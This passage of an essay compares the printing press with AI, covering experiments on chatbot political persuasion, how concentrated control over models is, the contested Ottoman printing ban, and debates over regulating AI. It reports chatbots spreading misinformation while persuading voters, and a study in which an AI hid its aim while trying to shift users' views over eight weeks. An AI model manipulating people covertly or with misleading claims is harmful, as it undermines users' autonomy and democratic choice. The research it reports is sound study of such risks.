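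Print did not immediately replace people's other sources of belief either. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, says in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* that people distrusted print at first because anybody could publish a pamphlet, and relied more on people they knew. This is close to Johns's view that readers had to work out whom to trust, and fits the importance of preachers and personal ties in the cities. Jarvis says he does not expect history to repeat itself.

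Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher drew nearly the opposite lesson from printing. In The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023), they wrote that the press caused "a profusion of modern human thought", while AI "reverses that process" by distilling what people have already written. They expected a few very large models, with control over them "highly concentrated". They feared that people would come to depend on answers that nobody could explain or check. If society failed to make human sense of those answers, they wrote, "alienation of society and even revolution may become likely".

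Kissinger and his co-authors write mostly about science in their history of printing. They say that printing let scholars repeat one another's findings, and that science earned trust because people could test each step. This is roughly Eisenstein's view, and Johns would object that printed books were not reliable to begin with. Kissinger and his co-authors base their warning on how AI works and who controls it, and use printing only as a contrast, so this dispute hardly affects the strength of the warning.

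Harari fears that society will splinter, while Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher fear that everyone will depend on the same few machines. Both dangers may be real, but we cannot judge from the history of printing which is more likely, because that depends on how companies design their products, and the sixteenth century had nothing comparable. Millions of people who put the same question to one model might end up with more similar opinions than readers of rival newspapers. But if the model tailored its answers to what each user already thought, users' opinions might end up further apart.

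### Profit from hostility

The argument about money has the best historical support. Printers made money from religious conflict, and Johan Knappe in Erfurt printed for both sides. Competition encouraged printers to publish more religious controversy. According to Axios, Dittmar and Seabold also found that one extra printing firm in a city lowered book prices by 25% within a decade. Dittmar thinks today's competition for attention may be having similar political effects.

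But printers sold whatever people wanted, including a great many of Luther's sermons, and hostility was only part of it.

Social media companies meet the second condition too. As Harari tells it, they set their algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site for longer, which meant more advertising. The algorithms did this best by provoking hate, fear and greed, though nobody at Facebook or YouTube had asked for hatred. A sixteenth-century printer had to guess what would sell and risk his paper on it, whereas an algorithm can test different content on millions of people and adjust. Ferguson adds that newspapers and magazines were the only printed works that tried to make money from advertising, whereas all the most important internet platforms do.

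This supports the prediction that platforms will show people more hostile material than they would otherwise see. Harari makes the stronger claim that the algorithms have put American democracy in danger, and supporting that claim requires evidence about how the material affects voters.

For now, this argument is sound for platforms but describes only a possibility for companies that sell chatbots. Kissinger and his co-authors expected these companies to sell subscriptions, and a subscriber pays the same whether he is angry or calm. A company with customers in every party also has a reason not to offend any of them. But it might please each customer by agreeing with him, much as Knappe sold each side its own pamphlets, and that could divide people without any hostility. If chatbots came to depend on advertising, their makers would have the same reason as Facebook to hold people's attention.

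### How a language model differs from a press

Harari himself thinks AI differs from printing in one way. "You invent a printing press, you decide what to print," he says, but an AI starts to make the decisions. He calls it an agent, not a tool. So far, that is only partly true of political persuasion. In the experiments described below, researchers told the models which side to argue for, and the models chose the arguments.

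Unlike a printing press, a language model can compose new text and reply to objections. In the 1520s, preachers did this work. They read Luther, put his case into words that suited their listeners, and answered questions afterwards. In this respect, a model is more like Zell, who preached in Strasbourg, than the press that printed his sermons. It can also do the work of the pamphlet, and can hold millions of conversations at once.

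The table compares the two technologies on the points that matter most for politics.

| | Printing in the 1520s | Leading language models | More or less dangerous than print? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Copies what a person has written | Compose new text for each user | More, because a campaign needs few skilled writers |
| Replies | None; the reader must ask someone | Answer objections at once | More |
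| Visibility | Opponents could buy a pamphlet and answer it | Conversations are private | More, because nobody can rebut what they haven't seen |
| Speed | Weeks or months to reach distant towns | Immediate | More, because there is less time to respond |
| Control | Many owners, under many rulers | A few companies | Less for misuse by fringe groups, more for misuse by the companies or by governments |
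| Correction | Errors stay in the copies already sold | The company can change the model for everyone | Less, if the company wants to correct them |

Emser could read Luther's pamphlets, and he filled a book with extracts from them to prove how dangerous they were. A candidate today can't do the same with what a chatbot told voters about her, because she can't see those conversations, though the company that runs the chatbot may be able to.

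The largest difference between printing and AI is how easily each can be controlled from the centre. Presses operated in some two hundred European cities, and when Duke Georg stopped the Leipzig printers from publishing Luther, the business moved to Erfurt. History News Network reports that Ferguson contrasts presses and the web, which are hard to control centrally, with the telegraph and the telephone, where whoever held the hub could dominate the rest of the network. By that standard the leading chatbots are more like the telephone network than the press, so the main fear should be domination. Harari mentions the hypothesis that AI will favour dictatorships, because it can process more information in one place than Soviet planners could. He also gives two reasons to doubt it: a central AI would still make mistakes, with nobody in a position to correct them, and a dictator should fear a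 subordinate cleverer than himself.

However, the companies' control is incomplete. Kissinger and his co-authors thought power might spread again as older models became cheaper. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that researchers have already trained very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge commercial ones. A political group could run such a model without any company monitoring its use.

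### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies with the psychologist David Rand as a senior author came out in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Video advertisements usually have a smaller effect. About a third of the effect of the AI conversations remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later.

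Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris voters towards him, and those arguing for Harris moved Trump voters towards her. Because chatbots can move people towards the other side instead of further into their own camp, they could reduce division as easily as increase it, depending on who gives them instructions.

The other study was much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with a model for two to ten turns and rate their agreement with statements before and after. The study covered 707 issues and 19 models. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation was 2.94 percentage points (41%) more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model, so the message must have moved people by about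 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The fixed message, the closest thing in these studies to a pamphlet, had about 70% of the effect of a conversation. Being able to reply makes AI more persuasive than a printed page, but fixed text alone produced most of the effect.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two studies, reports that every tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Further training of the finished model mattered more than size and allowed the small models to catch up. Newer models may well be more persuasive than GPT-4o, although *The Levers of Political Persuasion* suggests that size alone would add only a little.

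The most persuasive chatbots gave people the most information, and also the most misinformation. Rand told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth, which counts against Harari's expectation that fiction will win because it is simpler and more pleasant. The chatbots persuaded people with long lists of factual claims. AIhub quotes Rand's warning that such claims may be wrong, and that even accurate ones can mislead by omission. Vargiu and Nai add that the models were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, even when told to be truthful.

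Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) and Grok 4 (xAI) on issues that included raising the American minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling the models to rely on information made some more persuasive and others less, so the result about facts may not hold for every model.

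Getting people to act is harder than changing their survey answers, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizable effects on political actions as well as on attitudes.

There is a serious doubt about all of these results. Participants in the voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk with it (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas real voters can close the window. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment published in November, comes closer to ordinary use. It describes an attempt to shift people's views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, without telling them. The researchers chose the subject partly because many everyday conversations could lead to it. For comparison, they also gave 1,406 people a single conversation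 of the usual kind, in which the AI openly argued against their existing view.

The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had a tenth of that effect, about 0.05 points. This makes it less likely that a company could quietly change its users' politics by dropping hints. But the result covers only one issue, and a shift of 0.05 points could still matter across a whole country.

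None of these studies measured how AI affected an election result. That would require knowing who talked to a chatbot, what it told them and how they would have voted without it.

### Survey answers and conversions

Cities changed religion in the 1520s after years of preaching and pressure on the council, rather than because average opinion shifted by four points on a scale. The experiments measure only the first part of such a process, the effect of an argument on one person over minutes or weeks.

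These studies also report averages, which may hide the people who matter most. The pamphlets seem to have had much of their effect by winning over a small number of educated men who then spent years preaching. An AI campaign could likewise be important despite having almost no average effect, if it turned a few hundred people into committed organisers. Even a large average effect could come to nothing if everyone the campaign moved soon forgot about it. The study of political actions comes closest to testing this, but taking one action after a conversation is very different from risking one's life for a cause, as evangelical preachers in the Low Countries did.

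The eight-week experiment is closer to preaching in length but not in method. Zwingli told his listeners openly what he wanted them to believe, week after week, and they knew him. The AI in the experiment hid its purpose. In the other studies, the conversations in which the AI was open about its purpose were with a stranger, and most happened only once. A much better comparison with Zürich would be people spending years with an AI that they trusted and that argued openly for one side, but no study here has tested that.

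Small changes in public opinion could matter more in modern elections than they did in the Reformation. A council of a few dozen men could ignore a slight change, but in a close election it can decide the winner. AI could therefore affect who governs without converting anyone in the way Konstanz or Zürich converted. For AI to split a country as the Reformation split the Empire, the people it persuaded would also need their own organisations and leaders with the power to protect them.

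## Arguments from printing about whether to restrain AI

People also use the history of printing to argue about what governments should do about AI. Most of them oppose tight restrictions, and the comparison helps their case because hardly anyone today wishes the opponents of the press had won. They make four main arguments: attempts to stop AI will fail, countries that restrict it will fall behind, its benefits will outweigh the upheaval, and institutions will adapt in time. The first two are hard to reconcile, because restrictions can't make a country fall behind if they never work.

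### Do attempts to stop a technology always fail?

In a section headed "Resistance is futile", Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) points out that other craftsmen could copy Gutenberg's design, so every major European city had printers within half a century. AI is spreading in a similar way, because developers have released thousands of models that anyone can download.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe. In the early 1470s he complained to the doge, Venice's head of state, that printers were selling Ovid to young girls and putting scribes out of work. The doge ignored him. Transformer expects the economic backlash against AI to fail too, because very few groups of workers have ever kept a technology out for good.

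De Strata, a monk, failed to persuade Venice to ban the press, which is only weak evidence that a ban would have failed. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports that the scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there for twenty years. Counting from 1450, Paris got a press in about 1470, only a year after Venice, so the guild may not have delayed it much.

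Transformer's other main example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected regions and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Luddites lost to a state that wanted the machines, whereas people who want to restrain AI are asking the state to restrain it. Transformer also concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and other professionals, who have far more political influence than the Luddites had.

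States that tried to control what printers published had mixed results, as the Catholic indexes show. Much depended on whether officials believed in the rules. Palmer says in Conversations with Tyler's *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship* that many eighteenth-century French censors were recent literature graduates who let radical books through and hoped to be authors themselves. When Rome ordered Paris to burn the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment's major reference work, officials carried a copy to the burning, set it aside and burned theological treatises instead.

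Governments may find the most advanced AI easier to control than printing, because only a few companies make it. In June 2026 the United States was blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). This required restricting only one company, whereas controlling printing meant restricting hundreds of workshops. The futility argument is sound for openly released models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But it does not show that governments could not restrain the next generation of large models.

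### Did the Ottoman Empire ban printing?

Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, made the argument about falling behind at a conference in Abu Dhabi in 2023. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes him as saying that the Middle East banned the press for 200 years for reasons that sound familiar today: calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared fake copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers wanted to see first what printing did to other societies. Hetzner dates the decision to 1515 and writes that it led the Ottoman Empire to lose its place as a leading centre of culture. The Jordan Times' *Reading books* (2014) retells a similar story from *Why Nations Fail*, a bestseller by economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

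Coşgel and colleagues give reasons to doubt the usual story that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Ottoman Turkish in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. A writer named Mystakidis mentioned such an edict in a Turkish historical journal in 1911. Five years later, another contributor replied that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553, so Mystakidis could not have seen it. Nobody has found an edict banning printing since.

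In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traces the story that the sultans banned printing to early modern Europe, where scholars wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print and saw the lack of printing as a sign of inferiority. Ottoman writers adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. She concludes that the available sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). She also objects to historians repeatedly asking why the Ottomans did not print, because the question assumes that print would have revolutionised their society.

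The early reports can be read in other ways. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes a European account that the Ottomans would not print their sacred books because printed copies would no longer be scripture. This describes a belief about holy books rather than a law. Pearse also cites the historian John-Paul Ghobrial, who thinks one early reference may concern only non-Muslims printing in the language of their Muslim rulers.

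The Ottoman Empire had presses. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal set one up in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. In 1706 a press in Aleppo printed the New Testament in Arabic. Al Olama's claim that printing was banned in the Middle East for 200 years is therefore wrong as he stated it.

Coşgel and colleagues still believe that the sultans severely restricted printing in Arabic characters, which Ottoman Turkish also used. When İbrahim Müteferrika asked for permission to print in Turkish in the 1720s, the sultan said in his decree that the technology would be "unveiled like a bride", which suggests that he was lifting a restriction. The printed books in Arabic script that circulated in the Empire before the eighteenth century all came from abroad. Both facts are consistent with a ban, but also with a trade that had few customers, in which a new printer wanted official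 protection before he risked his money.

### Why a ruler might restrict the press

Coşgel and colleagues explain the restriction by the sultan's need for revenue. (Rubin is the economist who studied presses and Protestantism.) Religious scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made them readier to pay taxes. The scholars' influence depended on teaching in person, so printed books would have weakened it. Printing would have made the Empire richer but might have left the sultan with a smaller share. In their model:

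ruler's revenue = constant × θ × e^(γθ)

Here θ is the size of the economy relative to one without printing, so θ = 1 means no printing. The effect of printing on the ruler's legitimacy is γ, which is negative if printing damages it. Suppose a free press would double output and a restricted press would raise it by a quarter. The table shows the change in revenue compared with no printing, for three invented values of γ.

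| Damage to legitimacy | Restricted press | Free press | Ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight (γ = −0.3) | +16% | +48% | Free press |
| Moderate (γ = −0.8) | +2% | −10% | Restricted press |
| Severe (γ = −1.2) | −7% | −40% | Ban |

Coşgel and colleagues argue that European rulers were in the first position because they had come to depend less on the Church well before Gutenberg. A European king who banned the press would also have lost his printers to a rival.

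The theory explains why the Ottomans adopted firearms within a few decades of encountering them, which religious conservatism does not. Guns strengthened the sultan as well as his army. The theory also offers a reason why policy changed in the 1720s, when corruption and favouritism had damaged the religious scholars' reputation and local notables had become more useful to the state. But Coşgel and colleagues did not measure how much printing would have harmed anyone's legitimacy, and nobody knows the terms of the restriction they are trying to explain.

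The effects of the sultan's permission are also hard to interpret. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, his decree listed ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would "become numerous". Müteferrika and his successors printed only 33 books by the end of the century. This suggests that demand was low, but the state still limited who could print and banned the printing of religious books, which would probably have sold best, until 1802. The trade grew after 1831, when six new presses produced 278 books in a decade. The thesis *The Ottoman printing enterprise* found that even then, from 1831 to 1863, traditional and religious titles far outnumbered new ones.

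Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed very little before the nineteenth century, and official restrictions were probably part of the reason. The evidence that this made the Empire fall behind is much weaker. Ottoman armies besieged Vienna fourteen years after the supposed ban of 1515. Wages in Istanbul were already well below those of north-western Europe early in the sixteenth century, before printing could have made much difference. And the medieval Islamic scholarship that Hetzner mentions flourished with handwritten books. The decline in Italian scholars' output under Catholic censorship is better evidence that restrictions can hold a society back.

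If Coşgel and colleagues are right, the Ottoman case is mainly a warning about rulers' motives. The sultans adopted the technology that increased their power, but they restricted printing, which threatened it. A government today could do the same by buying AI for its army and police while limiting what AI its citizens can use.

### Do the later benefits justify the upheaval?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has several times used the history of printing to argue against restricting AI. At a trade fair, he compared the American block on Anthropic's models to banning the printing press. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports him saying at the same fair that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, but it still brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He thinks language models are the same kind of technology.

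Printing did bring large gains. Coşgel and colleagues cite research that links the number of books produced per person to the start of modern economic growth in Europe. But these gains came slowly, and other causes contributed. The rebels of 1525 had a printed argument against serfdom, but they lost, and serfdom survived in parts of Germany into the nineteenth century. If the century between the pamphlets of the 1520s and the Thirty Years' War weakens the case for blaming print for the war, the even longer gap before the Enlightenment also weakens the case for giving print full credit for it.

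The people harmed by the upheaval were also mostly not the people who gained from it. Transformer makes this point about the industrial revolution. In the decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits in Britain rose while wages and living standards did not, which economic historians call Engels' Pause. A cloth-cutter who lost his trade in 1812 got nothing from the higher wages of his grandchildren's time. A society that decides such a change is worth making has a reason to compensate the losers while they are still alive. Although he warns about overregulation, Al Olama wants to retrain workers whose jobs AI disrupts and offer early retirement to those too old to retrain.

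People also did not have to accept all of the upheaval to get the benefits of printing. Between 1555 and 1618 the Holy Roman Empire kept its presses and still avoided a general war, largely because of a political settlement.

One good outcome is also weak evidence that the outcome was likely. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has not shown that drunk driving is safe. Europe recovered from its religious wars, but nobody can rerun the sixteenth century to see how often it would. Other technologies add a little evidence, since most societies have eventually gained from them, but in all those cases people could repair the damage. Some AI researchers fear that people will lose control of AI permanently, leaving no later generation to enjoy the benefits. They may be wrong, but showing that requires evidence about AI.

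### How long institutions took to adapt

The last argument is that societies learn to live with a new medium. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) agree that editors, expert reviewing and libel laws tempered the effects of print. But they stress that such institutions "did not emerge on their own". People inside and outside the printing trade had to work for them and keep revising them.

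| Institution | Early example | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | Cologne, 1479; the whole Catholic Church, 1515 | 29; 65 |
| Printed newspapers | Strasbourg, 1605 | 155 |
| Learned journals | Paris and London, 1665 | 215 |
| Copyright law for authors | Britain's Statute of Anne, 1710 | 260 |
| Regular written reports by expert reviewers | Royal Society of London, 1830s | about 380 |

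The institutions that helped readers judge what was true came much later than those that protected rulers. Many scientific journals made outside reviewing routine only in the twentieth century. But these dates do not show how long adaptation has to take, because newspapers depended on regular postal services and journals on communities of scientists, neither of which existed in 1450. Societies adapting to AI can build on the courts, newspapers, journals and regulators they already have.

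Even so, Europeans had generations to discover what worked. If AI changes as much in five years as printing did in a century, a legislature may still be debating one kind of system when companies have moved on to another. Brookings warns that new technology brings upheaval "long before it permits stability", and calls for expert agencies that can act faster than existing ones. It also recommends supervising AI's effects instead of the technology. Its precedent is a poor one, because Leo X's 1515 order that the Church approve every new book did not stop Luther two years later.

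The law professor Gregory Dickinson draws the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of keeping up. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that legislators usually overreact to new technology and should rely on general laws against fraud, defamation and negligence, which judges can apply to any machine. He adds that large companies tend to shape specialised rules in their own favour. He presents printing as an early case in which people marvelled at a technology, then feared it, then legislated, with the Church moving to restrict the press as the Reformation spread. But popes had told officials to examine books on several occasions before the Reformation began in 1517.

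Dickinson's proposal suits familiar harms such as scams, where a victim can sue and a court can award money. But a court normally acts after the damage, needs a defendant it can identify, and may take years. A right to sue would be little use against a harm that nobody could repair or pay for, such as a major attack on essential services.

Acting early also has drawbacks, because first attempts can last. Palmer told the University of Chicago that copyright rules left over from the British Empire kept a reader in Australia from getting one of her e-books until a British publisher had issued it. England's press licensing law, by contrast, had an expiry date. Parliament let it lapse in 1695, and printers there never needed a licence again. Early AI rules could also be written to expire unless legislators renewed them.

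### Is a language model like a press?

All these arguments assume that AI is similar enough to printing for the comparison to be useful. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, wrote the 2025 article with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans to defend that assumption. They see a large model as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, like writing, print and libraries, and they think it is a mistake to see it as an intelligent agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on letters by many earlier applicants, and on the judgement of workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind.

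Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce masses of information to something usable, such as a price or an official category. Every such summary leaves something out, which can favour one group over another. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let people buy grain without inspecting it. But grain elevator owners learned to mix in just enough good grain to get a poor batch into a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had supplied the grain. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce similar disputes, especially because models work worst on unusual cases.

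The obvious reply is that AI systems, unlike printing presses, can keep working without a person operating them. Leading systems now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They choose the steps, run the code, find out what failed and try something else. The ability to compose text is the difference from printing that matters most for persuasion, but these systems do far more than that. When Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", they were describing systems that did much less on their own.

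Farrell and Shalizi still reject the idea that large models are developing into agents with their own motives. Their best defence is the comparison with bureaucracies, which carry out long tasks and produce results that no single person chose, without having a mind. An AI system could likewise act for a long time without goals of its own. This is a fair point about motives, but it compares AI with organisations instead of print. An organisation that acts in the world needs supervision, whereas a book needs none once the printer has sold it. A bureaucracy also consists of people who can refuse to go along, as the bishop's representatives at Innsbruck refused to go along with Kramer, while a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

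The two views are partly compatible, because a system can be made from other people's writing and still act by itself. They lead to policies that differ mainly in when to intervene.

| Policy question | If AI is mainly a cultural technology | If AI systems also act on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter who owns the models? | Yes, because owners can keep gains that depend on other people's work | Even more, because owners also control a workforce |
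| Is it enough to punish harm afterwards? | Often, as with libel and fraud | No, if the harm is fast or permanent; developers should test systems before release |
| Do restrictions amount to censorship? | They can, if they limit what people read and write | Less so, if they limit what a system can do |

LeCun's comparison with banning the press is therefore strongest for an AI that answers questions. Stopping people from asking a model about history or religion restricts knowledge, much as an index of banned books did. The history of censorship gives no reason to oppose a rule that stops a model from running commands on a hospital's computers without permission, because that rule does not restrict knowledge. The hard cases are models that can both answer questions and run commands, because withholding a dangerous one also withholds all the useful information it could provide.

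Palmer gives a reason to be careful with either kind of rule. She told Conversations with Tyler that governments seldom build a new institution to censor something, because they can adapt an existing one. When films gained sound, several countries set up controls to keep out bad language, and officials later used the same controls against discussions of communism. An agency with the power to block dangerous AI models could likewise end up blocking models whose political answers a government disliked. A law that let the agency test only for specific abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, would make this harder if courts enforced the limit.
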